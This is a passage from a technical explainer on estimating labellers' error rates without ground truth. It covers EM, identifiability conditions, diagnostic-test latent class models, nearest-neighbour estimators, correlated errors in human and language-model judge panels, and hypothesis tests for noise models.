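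- Labellers are conditionally independent, which means that once the true label is known, one person's error says nothing about another's.

This approach does not use the examples' features. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes applications to crowdsourced text labels, laboratory tests and astronomical images, among others.

Suppose 80 percent of the photographs in a set show cats, and three volunteers label all of them. The first two are the volunteers from the earlier examples.

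| Volunteer | Calls a cat "cat" | Calls a dog "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Second** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Third** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If we knew these rates, we could work out the probable true label of each photograph. If we knew the true labels, we could count the rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, such as the share of votes for each class, and alternates between the two:

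1. **Expectation step.** For each photograph and class, multiply the class's share by the probability that each volunteer would give that class the label they gave. Scale the results to sum to one.
2. **Maximisation step.** Recalculate the class shares and each volunteer's matrix by counting, with each photograph split between the classes according to those probabilities.

Suppose the first volunteer says "cat" and the other two say "dog". With the rates in the table, the result for a cat is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0432, and for a dog it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0252. The photograph therefore shows a cat with probability 0.63, although the majority said "dog". In the maximisation step, the photograph counts as 0.63 of a cat and 0.37 of a dog.

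Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". Each round leaves the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Running it from several starting points helps to detect this and can also show whether different error rates fit the labels equally well.

### Solving the case of three labellers

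With two classes and three labellers, we can find the error rates without EM. The covariance of two volunteers is the probability that both say "cat", minus what that probability would be if their labels were unrelated. Under conditional independence, the only reason for them to agree more than chance is that both respond to the true animal. If π is the share of cats, the covariance of volunteers i and j is

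Cov(i, j) = π(1 − π) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ

J, in the last column of the table, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the share of cats labelled "cat", and specificity is the share of dogs labelled "dog". A volunteer who ignores the photographs has a J of zero.

In unlimited data, the covariances would be 0.056 for the first and second volunteers, 0.0672 for the first and third, and 0.048 for the second and third. The error rates follow in four steps:

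1. To isolate the first volunteer, multiply the two covariances that involve them and divide by the other one: 0.056 × 0.0672 / 0.048 = 0.0784. The other volunteers' J values cancel, which leaves π(1 − π)J₁². Its square root is 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the second volunteer and 0.24 for the third. These are the three J values up to a common factor, √(π(1 − π)).
2. To find that factor, code "cat" as 1 and "dog" as 0, subtract each volunteer's average, multiply the three results for each photograph, and average over all photographs. This third moment equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J₁J₂J₃, which here is −0.02016.
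3. Divide the third moment by 0.28 × 0.20 × 0.24. The result, −1.5, equals (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)), so π is 0.8 and the common factor is 0.4. The J values are therefore 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6.
4. The first volunteer says "cat" for 76 percent of all photographs. Their rate for cats is 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9, and their rate for dogs is 0.76 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.2.

The square roots in step 1 could also be negative. In that case 20 percent of the photographs show cats, and all three volunteers usually call cats "dog" and dogs "cat". Every combination of labels has the same probability as before, so no amount of data can rule out this solution. We have to assume that one particular volunteer does better than chance. We can then tell from the signs of the covariances whether the others do too.

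Three binary labels have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent known numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the share of cats and two error rates for each volunteer. Estimating them uses all the known numbers and leaves almost nothing to test the model's assumptions. A fourth volunteer would give 15 known numbers for nine unknowns.

Weak labellers' error rates are hard to estimate even though they are identifiable. Suppose half the photographs show cats and each volunteer is right 55 percent of the time for both animals. Each J is then 0.1, and the covariance between any two volunteers' labels is 0.0025. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of a covariance is about 0.008, three times the covariance. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the covariance would take about a million photographs.

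### Two tests in two populations

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an established one that also makes mistakes. If they treat the established test as ground truth, they count some of its errors against the new test. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate both error rates if researchers apply both tests to two populations with different rates of disease.

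In a single population, two tests give three known numbers for five unknowns. If the tests have the same error rates in a second population, it adds three known numbers but only one unknown, its disease rate, which makes six of each. The swapped solution remains, and Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test is better than chance. Two volunteers could use the same approach by labelling two albums that contain different shares of cats.

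Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data covered 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 percent.

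They compared these figures with the results for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent of those cases, which agreed with the figures well within the sampling error. However, this check used data from the same sanatorium study as the second population, and it did not cover false positives.

The example also fits the assumptions imperfectly. Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests measure a skin reaction. Equal error rates are doubtful if advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease.

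An older, simpler method uses nearly pure populations instead. It estimates the false positive rate from a population where the disease is rare and the false negative rate from one where it is common, much as the selective estimator estimates a row of T from a group of similar examples. The populations in the Tine test data were extreme enough that this method did almost as well as Hui and Walter's model, giving false positive and false negative rates of 1.7 and 3.4 percent, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 percent from the model.

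### Why a third label helps

Most datasets have more than two classes. The main result for them comes from Joseph Kruskal, who studied three-way tables in the 1970s. His condition uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, which is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. Allman, Matias and Rhodes, in *Identifiability of latent class models with many observed variables*, state the result for hidden classes. Three conditionally independent labels identify the class shares and all three matrices, up to swapping the names of the classes, if

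r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2K + 2

K is the number of classes, which must be known, and every class must have a positive share. A K × K matrix with full rank has a Kruskal rank of K, so the Kruskal ranks of three such matrices add up to 3K, which is enough for any K of two or more.

To see what the third label adds, let M be the table of joint probabilities for the first two volunteers' labels. M equals T₁ᵀDT₂, where D is the diagonal matrix of class shares. As with a single label, different factors can give the same product, so M alone does not determine them.

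Now let M_cat be the same table, but with the probability that the third volunteer also says "cat". It equals T₁ᵀDET₂, where E has the third volunteer's two rates on its diagonal, 0.7 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. Then

M_cat M⁻¹ = T₁ᵀ E (T₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The left side contains only observable quantities. Its eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.1, the third volunteer's rates. Its eigenvectors, each scaled so that its entries sum to one, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the rows of the first volunteer's matrix.

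### Three labels or 2K − 1?

Liu and colleagues applied Kruskal's condition to label noise. They proved that three independent labels drawn from the same T identify it if T has full rank. They also describe three labels as necessary, which they prove with an example that has two classes and two labels:

| | Share of positives | Positives labelled negative | Negatives labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
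| **First explanation** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Second explanation** | 0.8 | 0.242 | 0.07 |

Under either explanation, both labels are positive 46 percent of the time and both are negative 22 percent of the time. Noise is uniform under the first explanation but not the second, so two labels per example are not enough to tell whether noise is uniform. A third label makes it possible to tell, because all three would be positive 36.1 percent of the time under the first explanation and 34.8 percent under the second.

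With more classes, two labels are generally too few. For ten classes, two labels from the same T give 54 known numbers for 99 unknowns. Two labels can still be enough under a stronger assumption. If binary noise is uniform with rate e, two labels disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so e can be calculated from how often they disagree.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, conclude that identification requires at least 2K − 1 labels per example. This agrees with the three-label result for two classes, but requires 19 labels instead of three for ten classes. The results differ for more than two classes because Nguyen and colleagues do not assume that T has full rank.

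Both numbers follow from the extension of Kruskal's condition to any number of labels. If p labels come from a matrix with Kruskal rank r, the condition becomes p(r − 1) ≥ 2K − 1. With ten classes and full rank, r is 10 and three labels are enough. If r is 5, the condition requires five labels. If we know only that no two rows are the same, r may be as low as 2, and the condition then requires 19.

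Suppose the photographs also include foxes, but the volunteers never use the label "fox". They call 80 percent of cats, 20 percent of dogs and 50 percent of foxes "cat", and the rest "dog". The row for foxes is the average of the other two rows, so the matrix does not have full rank, and r is 2.

With three labels per photograph, we then know only how often zero, one, two or three of them are "cat", which gives three independent known numbers. The three rates and two class shares make five unknowns. Five labels per photograph give five known numbers, in line with 2K − 1.

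Nguyen and colleagues object that full rank becomes harder to guarantee as the number of classes grows, and that it is unclear what the condition requires of an annotator. The fox example partly answers this by showing that the labels for each class must have a pattern that no mixture of the other classes could produce. This seems likely when people usually recognise each class, but barely meeting the condition is also a problem. If the volunteers labelled 2 percent of foxes correctly, T would have full rank and three labels would suffice in theory, but the estimate would depend heavily on that 2 percent. If two classes have identical rows in T, no number of labels can separate them.

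Having more known numbers than unknowns also doesn't guarantee that the parameters can be recovered. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four binary observations. It has 14 unknowns and 15 known numbers, but infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data.

### Three labels for one photograph are not enough

Liu and colleagues describe their theorem as a result about individual instances, but it assumes that we know the joint distribution of the three labels. Three labels for one photograph are a single draw from that distribution, so they are not enough to recover the photograph's own matrix, T(x).

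Unlimited labels for the photograph would not reveal all of T(x) either. If the photograph shows a cat, every label comes from the "cat" row, so the "dog" row remains unknown, as in the earlier case where the true class was certain. Kruskal's condition is not met here because it requires every class to have a positive share.

The theorem can apply if the true label is random given x, for example when some photographs with the features x show cats and others show dogs. However, the two rows of T(x) can differ only if the volunteers have information that x leaves out. If x included everything they could see, they could not distinguish cats from dogs with the same x, so the rows would be identical and we could learn nothing about the true class from the labels.

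In practice, x is often a summary computed by a neural network, and people looking at the photograph see details that the summary leaves out. The theorem is therefore most useful for groups of examples that share a noise matrix. The whole dataset is one such group under class-conditional noise, but under instance-dependent noise someone has to find the groups first, and repeated labels alone don't show which examples belong together.

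### Nearest neighbours as substitute labellers

Most datasets have only one label per example. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* replaces the missing labels with those of similar examples. Its estimator, called HOC for "high-order consensus", assumes 2-NN clusterability, meaning that every example has the same true class as its two nearest neighbours. It works in three steps:

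1. Find the two nearest neighbours of each example, using features from a neural network.
2. Count how often each single label, pair of labels and triple of labels occurs in these groups of three.
3. Search for the T and class shares that best reproduce those frequencies.

For cats and dogs, step 3 includes the equation P(all three labels are "cat") = π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₂³, where π is the fraction of examples that are truly cats, e₁ is the error rate for cats and e₂ is the error rate for dogs. With exact frequencies, the solution is unique if clusterability holds, T is invertible, each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its row, and the three labels are conditionally independent. The method does not require the true class of any group, and the majority label in a group can be wrong.

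If neighbours sometimes belong to different classes, HOC counts the difference as label noise. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and dogs and every label is correct, but any two photographs in a group show different animals 10 percent of the time. An error rate of 5.3 percent for both classes, with perfect clusterability, would produce the same frequencies. HOC would therefore report noise in correct labels, and its model would fit them with no sign of a problem.

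Labels can also look more accurate than they are when their errors are not conditionally independent. For example, the nearest neighbours of a hairless cat are probably other hairless cats, which volunteers tend to mislabel in the same way, so the wrong labels would agree.

The HOC paper reports tests of clusterability that used the true labels. With features from a network trained on true labels, more than 99.8 percent of the groups in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shared a class. But anyone who needs HOC lacks true labels to train on. With features from a network trained on labels with 40 percent instance-dependent noise, the share fell to 78–80 percent on CIFAR-10 and 65–68 percent on CIFAR-100.

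Liu and colleagues justify clusterability with a theorem, but it assumes a dataset so large that each possible example appears at least three times, which makes the nearest neighbours exact copies. Real photographs rarely repeat, so the measured shares are better evidence for clusterability than the theorem.

### How much the features matter

In the CIFAR-10 experiments described above, Liu and colleagues ran HOC on features from three networks trained on CIFAR-100. The first network's training labels had 10 percent uniform noise. The next table adds three noise settings and converts the errors to the percentage of probability misplaced in each row of T, as in the earlier comparison of single-label estimators.

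| Features used by HOC | 40% pair flips | 50% instance-dependent | 60% instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("no noise" answer) | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Network trained on noisy labels | 76 | 35 | 31 |
| SimCLR | 22 | 13 | 13 |
| IPIRM | 19 | 11 | 12 |

With the first network and pair flips, HOC did much worse than assuming no noise. Better features cut the error to about a quarter of its earlier value, but the remaining 19 percent is still large. In the earlier comparison, total variation regularisation had an error of 1.6 percent at the same level of pair flips, though it trained its network on CIFAR-10 itself. A single matrix can at best describe the average error rates of instance-dependent noise, so a low error in these columns does not mean that HOC recovered T(x).

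HOC did better on real human errors. For the HOC paper, Mechanical Turk workers labeled each CIFAR-10 training image once. On these labels, HOC misplaced about 5 percent of the probability per row.

Error rates are harder to estimate for text and tables because similar examples are harder to find. In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) tested HOC, T-revision and confident learning on such data with about 30 percent noise. The error in the estimate of T exceeded 5 percent in 83 percent of the tests and 10 percent in 57 percent. For comparison, setting every entry of T to one half would give an error of 20 percent when there are two classes.

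To fix this, they remove correlations between the features and give more weight to features that carry more information about the noisy labels. They prove that, under conditions on the noise, one version of this information measure ranks features in the same order as it would with the true labels. If volunteers make systematic mistakes, though, a feature that predicts those mistakes could also get a high weight.

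### Estimating a matrix for each neighbourhood

HOC can also estimate T(x) locally if nearby examples share a transition matrix, an assumption called noise clusterability in the HOC paper. In that paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, HOC was run separately on 300 overlapping neighbourhoods of about 250 images each. On the human labels, the local matrices misplaced about 5.5 percent of the probability per row, slightly more than the single matrix for the whole dataset.

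The local matrices were more useful under heavy artificial noise that varied between images. At 60 percent noise, they raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.7 to 77.4 percent, but on CIFAR-100 they lowered it from 53.0 to 49.8 percent, even with neighbourhoods of 10,000 images. A matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 free entries, nearly one for each image in the neighbourhood.

Small neighbourhoods also conflict with the requirement that every class be present. If the features are good, the 250 nearest neighbours of a cat are nearly all cats, and their labels contain almost no information about the error rates for dogs. But if the neighbourhood contains many classes, the two nearest neighbours are more likely to differ in their true class.

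### Other substitutes for repeated labels

Features can take the place of labellers more directly. In Liu and colleagues' theorem for groups with a shared T, each feature acts like a weak labeller with a Kruskal rank of at least 2. For one noisy label with full rank and d conditionally independent features, Kruskal's condition becomes K + 2d ≥ 2K + d. This simplifies to d ≥ K, which gives the K features mentioned earlier.

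Fewer features are enough if we accept a guarantee that holds for almost all parameter values rather than all. Allman and colleagues show that we can treat several observations as a single observation with more possible values. With ten classes and five yes-or-no features, we can group two features to get four combinations and the other three to get eight. Together with the ten possible noisy labels, that gives 4 + 8 + 10 = 22, exactly the 2K + 2 required.

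Liu and colleagues state a lower bound of three features for this case, but their proof needs three in each of the two groups. Three yes-or-no features and one noisy label would give only 79 known numbers for 129 unknowns.

Nguyen and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of noisy labels for each example from its own label and those of its nearest neighbours. They then draw at least 2K − 1 artificial labels from this distribution and run EM on them. This meets the required number of labels, but the artificial labels add no information to the dataset. Recovering the true labels must therefore depend on the assumption that people label similar examples alike, and on the starting values and priors used in EM.

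Liu and colleagues caution that neural networks trained in similar ways are likely to make dependent errors, so using them as extra labellers may not provide the independent labels that the theorem requires.

Where an example can have several labels, those labels can help to identify each other's error rates. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that the noisy labels for three classes are enough to identify the matrix of error rates for one of them, if the other two noisy labels are independent once that class's true label is known. This condition may not hold when the tags "sofa" and "lead" are used to estimate errors in the tag "cat". Sofas are usually indoors and dogs wear leads mostly outdoors, so the two tags would probably be related even among photographs without a cat.

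## When labellers make the same mistakes

The calculation from three labels depends on conditional independence, but people who look at the same photograph often make the same mistake for the same reason. If a hairless cat looks like a dog to one volunteer, it probably looks like a dog to the next, so their agreement may be evidence only of how the animal looks.

### Two explanations for the same votes

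Suppose half the photographs in a set show cats and half show dogs, and one cat in ten is hairless. The three volunteers from the earlier example label hairless cats exactly as they label dogs. The first volunteer therefore calls 90 percent of ordinary cats "cat", but only 20 percent of hairless ones.

Among all cats, the volunteers' errors are now dependent. If the first volunteer labels a cat "dog", the chance that the cat is hairless rises from 10 to 47 percent, so the other two are more likely to mislabel it too.

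Now suppose the hairless animals are really dogs. Cats then make up 45 percent of the photographs, and the errors are conditionally independent.

| | Hairless animals are cats | Hairless animals are dogs |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of cats** | 50% | 45% |
| **First volunteer calls a cat "cat"** | 83% | 90% |
| **Second volunteer calls a cat "cat"** | 75% | 80% |
| **Third volunteer calls a cat "cat"** | 64% | 70% |
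| **Errors conditionally independent?** | No | Yes |

Every combination of votes has the same probability under both explanations, even with a thousand such volunteers. The EM algorithm would return the right-hand column in either case. The independence model would tend to pass any goodness-of-fit test, because the votes follow it exactly. Votes can therefore contradict conditional independence but never confirm it. Kruskal's condition doesn't resolve this, because it assumes independence.

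The same argument works for any group of examples. Whatever true labels we assign to them, some pattern of joint errors reproduces the votes. The hairless animals were ambiguous with one label per photograph, and they remain ambiguous with more labels unless we assume that most labellers recognise every kind of cat.

### Counting what can be tested

The earlier count of known and unknown numbers for three volunteers extends to n people. Their binary labels have 2ⁿ − 1 free frequencies, and the independence model has 2n + 1 unknowns. Allowing dependence between each pair of people, with separate amounts for cats and dogs, adds n(n − 1) unknowns.

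| Labellers | Free frequencies | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, dependence in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

With three labellers, the only check on the independence model is whether its solution consists of valid probabilities. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out that adding dependence terms to a model of three tests leaves too little information for a unique estimate. Their method alternates between estimating the dependence and the error rates, and needs suitable starting values.

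Four labellers leave six spare frequencies, which is enough to test independence but not to estimate the dependence in every pair. Six labellers leave enough to estimate it in every pair, but errors can also depend on each other in groups of three or four. A model that allows every form of dependence has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns, more than twice the number of frequencies for any n.

Analysts therefore have to choose a form of dependence, often with little guidance from the data. In 2004 the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd compared one form in which difficulty varies continuously from case to case with another in which there are some cases that every test classifies correctly, and tests can err only on the rest. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports in its summary of this line of work that the choice of model substantially changed the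 estimated error rates, yet the two forms were typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

Real data show a similar problem. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients from a hospital in Thailand. Four of the tests detect antibodies, and the fifth is a bacterial culture. The researchers estimated how many infections the culture detects under three assumptions about the antibody tests:

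- 60 percent if their errors are dependent only among infected patients
- 74 percent if their errors are dependent only among uninfected patients
- 67 percent if their errors are dependent in both groups

The third model predicted the data best, but the other two were close behind. The uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap, so sampling error may explain some of the differences between them.

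### How wrong the independence model can be

In simulations, researchers know the true error rates, so they can measure how wrongly assuming independence affects the estimates. Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 people and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. As in the melioidosis data, four tests were similar and the fifth was independent of them. When the similar tests tended to miss the same infected people, the independence model's 95 percent interval for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value in only 8 percent of the datasets.

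The model misjudged the independent test most because the other four could outvote it. If all four miss an infection, the model concludes that the person is probably healthy and counts the fifth test's correct result as a false alarm. Similarly, a volunteer who recognises hairless cats could look careless next to colleagues who don't.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, asked whether standard checks would reveal such a problem. They simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which made dependent errors on people with the disease. They varied the sample size, the disease rate, the accuracy of the tests and the strength of the dependence, and simulated 1,000 datasets for each of the 504 settings.

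The independence model overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by 40 in some datasets. Depending on the method, checks of overall fit detected a problem in 65 to 74 percent of the datasets. Checks of individual pairs flagged the dependent pair in only 10 to 12 percent, but flagged the two independent tests in 50 to 65 percent.

For example, in one setting all four tests are 90 percent accurate, so without dependence every pair would agree on 82 percent of people. Dependence raises the agreement of the first two tests to 87 percent. The independence model accounts for most of this increase by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests and underestimating the accuracy of the other two. It then predicts that the other two agree on 79 percent of people instead of the observed 82, so the check flags them. The checks reliably found the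 right pair in some settings where the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

Larger samples made the problem easier to detect, but they also narrowed the intervals around the wrong estimates. The 95 percent intervals for the two overestimated sensitivities contained the true value about 18 percent of the time across all sample sizes, and only 5 percent of the time with 5,000 people.

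These simulations may exaggerate the usual bias, because they set the correlation between the two tests among people with the disease to 0.5 or 0.9. Schoneberg and colleagues calculated the dependence between tests in two studies where the disease status was known, on a scale where 1 means two tests err on exactly the same cases. Two blood tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs scored 0.33 or 0.49, depending on the animals' true status. A stool examination and a blood test for a parasitic worm scored about 0.18, so even tests that work in different ways can share errors.

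If researchers know which tests are dependent, they can correct for much of the bias. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated 36 scenarios, most based on real studies, with 1,250 datasets each. Models that included the right dependent pairs had much less bias than the independence model, whose bias generally remained as the samples grew.

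They also tried models that include every possible pair and shrink weak dependence towards zero, so nobody has to name the dependent pairs in advance. In the most complex scenario, with 2,000 people, these models identified the truly dependent pairs only 13 to 15 percent of the time. With 5,000 people they identified more, but between 41 and 57 percent of the runs failed to converge on a stable answer.

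A model that fits the data badly can still estimate the error rates well. In the scenarios based on HIV tests, the independence model fitted poorly but estimated the error rates without bias, probably because two of the four tests detected almost every infection.

### When the independence solution breaks down

Even three labellers can sometimes produce votes that independent errors could not. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, solve the equations for three binary classifiers algebraically and look for signs in the solution that the errors were dependent. In the notation of the earlier example, the share of cats is

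½ × (1 − m / √(m² + 4 × c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃))

where m is the third moment and the c's are the covariances of the three pairs. The mirror solution has a plus sign in place of the minus. In the earlier example m is −0.02016 and the square root is 0.0336, which gives a share of 0.8.

Under conditional independence, the product of the three covariances can't be negative, because each volunteer's J appears in it twice. Dependent errors can make it so negative that the formula takes the square root of a negative number and gives no real-number estimate of the share of cats.

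Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, gives an example with three classifiers and 1,000 census records, 400 of them in the first class. Two of the classifiers made strongly correlated errors, and the formula for estimating the size of that class gave an imaginary solution. But in another test on the same kind of data, the formula gave an ordinary-looking estimate of 211 records instead of 400.

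A stricter check uses the fact that a finite dataset contains a whole number of cats. The true share of cats is therefore a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational result shows that the errors in the sample were not exactly uncorrelated. The check has limited practical use, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge. It is too sensitive, because even errors that arise independently are slightly correlated by chance in almost any sample. In a test on artificial data with fairly weak correlations, the solution was irrational but still gave an estimate of 362 items for a class of 400, while majority voting gave 443.

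With four classifiers, one can apply the formula to each of the four possible groups of three. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that if all four solutions agree, the errors are uncorrelated. The hairless cats are a counterexample to the conjecture as stated. If a fourth volunteer also labels them like dogs, every group of three gives an estimate of 45 percent cats, although the true share is 50 percent and the errors are correlated.

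Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) drops the independence assumption in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* and works out only which scores are arithmetically possible. In one example, GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and called three of them ties. If eight of the pairs were really ties, GPT-4 identified at most three of them. Disagreements also limit the possible scores, because two graders who disagree about a pair can't both be right about it.

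Such constraints can sometimes prove that at least one grader falls short of a required accuracy, whatever the correct answers are. But if all the graders give identical answers, they could all be right every time or all be wrong every time. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore distinguishes logical consistency, which one can check from the answers alone, from soundness, which takes an answer key to check.

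### Human labels for CIFAR-10

Researchers can measure shared errors directly in CIFAR-10N, because each image has both an official label and labels from crowd workers. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The three sets of labels have error rates of 17.23, 18.12 and 17.64 percent.

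All three workers agreed on 60.27 percent of the images. For 40.21 percent, at least one worker gave a wrong label, so all three were correct on the remaining 59.79 percent. The table compares these results with what independent errors would produce if every image had the same chance of a mistake.

| | Observed | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| **All three labels correct** | 59.79% | 55.8% |
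| **Majority vote wrong** | 9.03% | 5.7–8.3% |
| **All three agree on a wrong label** | 0.48% | at most 0.55% |

The ranges depend on how often two workers who are both wrong choose the same label. When all three labels differed, Wei and colleagues chose one at random, and the calculation for the majority vote uses the same rule.

All three workers were correct on about 2,000 more images than expected if their errors were independent, far more than chance would explain. The majority vote was also wrong more often than expected under independence. The workers therefore tended to make mistakes on the same images.

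Shared bias is only one possible explanation. The noise could be class-conditional. Suppose workers mislabel 5 percent of the images in five classes and 30.3 percent in the other five, with independent errors within each class. The overall error rate is then 17.7 percent, and all three labels are correct on 59.8 percent of the images, as observed. The noise could also be instance-dependent. If every class contains equal numbers of easy images with a 5 percent error rate and hard images with a 30.3 percent error rate, the overall figures are the same. The overall agreement rate can't distinguish these explanations, but the official labels allow a more detailed test, described in the next section.

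All three workers rarely made the same mistake. When they agreed, their label matched the official one 99.2 percent of the time. Some of the roughly 240 exceptions may be mistakes in the official labels, since the audit described earlier estimated that 0.54 percent of the labels in the CIFAR-10 test set are wrong. The ten categories are easy for most people, so unanimous mistakes may be more common in harder tasks.

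Someone without the official labels would see only the 60.27 percent agreement. If they assumed independent errors with one rate for every image, and ignored the rare cases of unanimous mistakes, they would estimate an error rate of 15.5 percent instead of 17.7. The estimate is too low because clustered mistakes leave more images with full agreement than independent ones would.

### Language models as extra labellers

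Language models can label examples cheaply, so researchers often use panels of them instead of several people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

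To express how much the models' errors overlapped, Kohli calculated the effective number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8, though those annotators also helped to define the correct answers.

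All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of the items they agreed on. The dataset includes many sentences chosen because people disagree on them, so unanimous answers may be more reliable on simpler tasks.

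Difficult items seem to explain only a little of the overlap. Kohli simulated independent judges whose error rates varied with how much humans disagreed about an item. The real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated one, and difficulty accounted for only 7 to 14 percent of that gap. But human disagreement may be a poor measure of what is difficult for language models. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap.

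Shared errors can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which one model judged other models' answers. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

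More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with reference labels. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

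The errors of the large commercial models correlated only weakly (0.07) with those of the small models. A mixed panel of eleven judges was therefore equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate, at 91.5 percent against 93.3 percent, because the small models were wrong much more often.

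The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation across the panel can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to look for shared mistakes and choose a voting rule.

All these correlations depend on the reference labels being right. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges are each 95 percent accurate with independent errors, and 3 percent of the reference labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to be 92 percent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33 between judges. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the reference labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed. But they report this check only for the ten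 weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Some of the 0.56 correlation among the stronger judges could therefore come from wrong reference labels.

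## Tests of which noise model a dataset follows

When testing a noise model, the null hypothesis is that the labels follow that model. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and a small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis. But a noise model makes predictions about noisy labels only when combined with an assumption about the true labels. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the model, the assumption, or both are wrong.

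### Equal or unequal error rates

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) tests whether two classes have the same error rate. The null hypothesis is uniform noise, which includes the case of no noise. The alternative is class-conditional noise with unequal rates.

The test needs examples for which each class has a clean probability of one half. The paper calls these anchor points too, although they are the opposite of the usual anchor points, whose class is certain. Uniform noise leaves the probabilities at one half. If cats have error rate e₁ and dogs e₂, then by the central equation, the noisy probability of "cat" for these examples is (1 − e₁ + e₂)/2. This is 0.55 for both the first volunteer, with error rates of 10 and 20 percent, and the second, with rates of 20 and 30 percent, because it depends only on the difference between the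 rates.

The test has three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression to the noisy labels. This model assumes that the log-odds of a label change linearly with the features.
2. Take the model's probability of "cat" for a toss-up example and calculate its standard error.
3. Divide the probability's distance from one half by the standard error. At the 5 percent level, reject uniform noise if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

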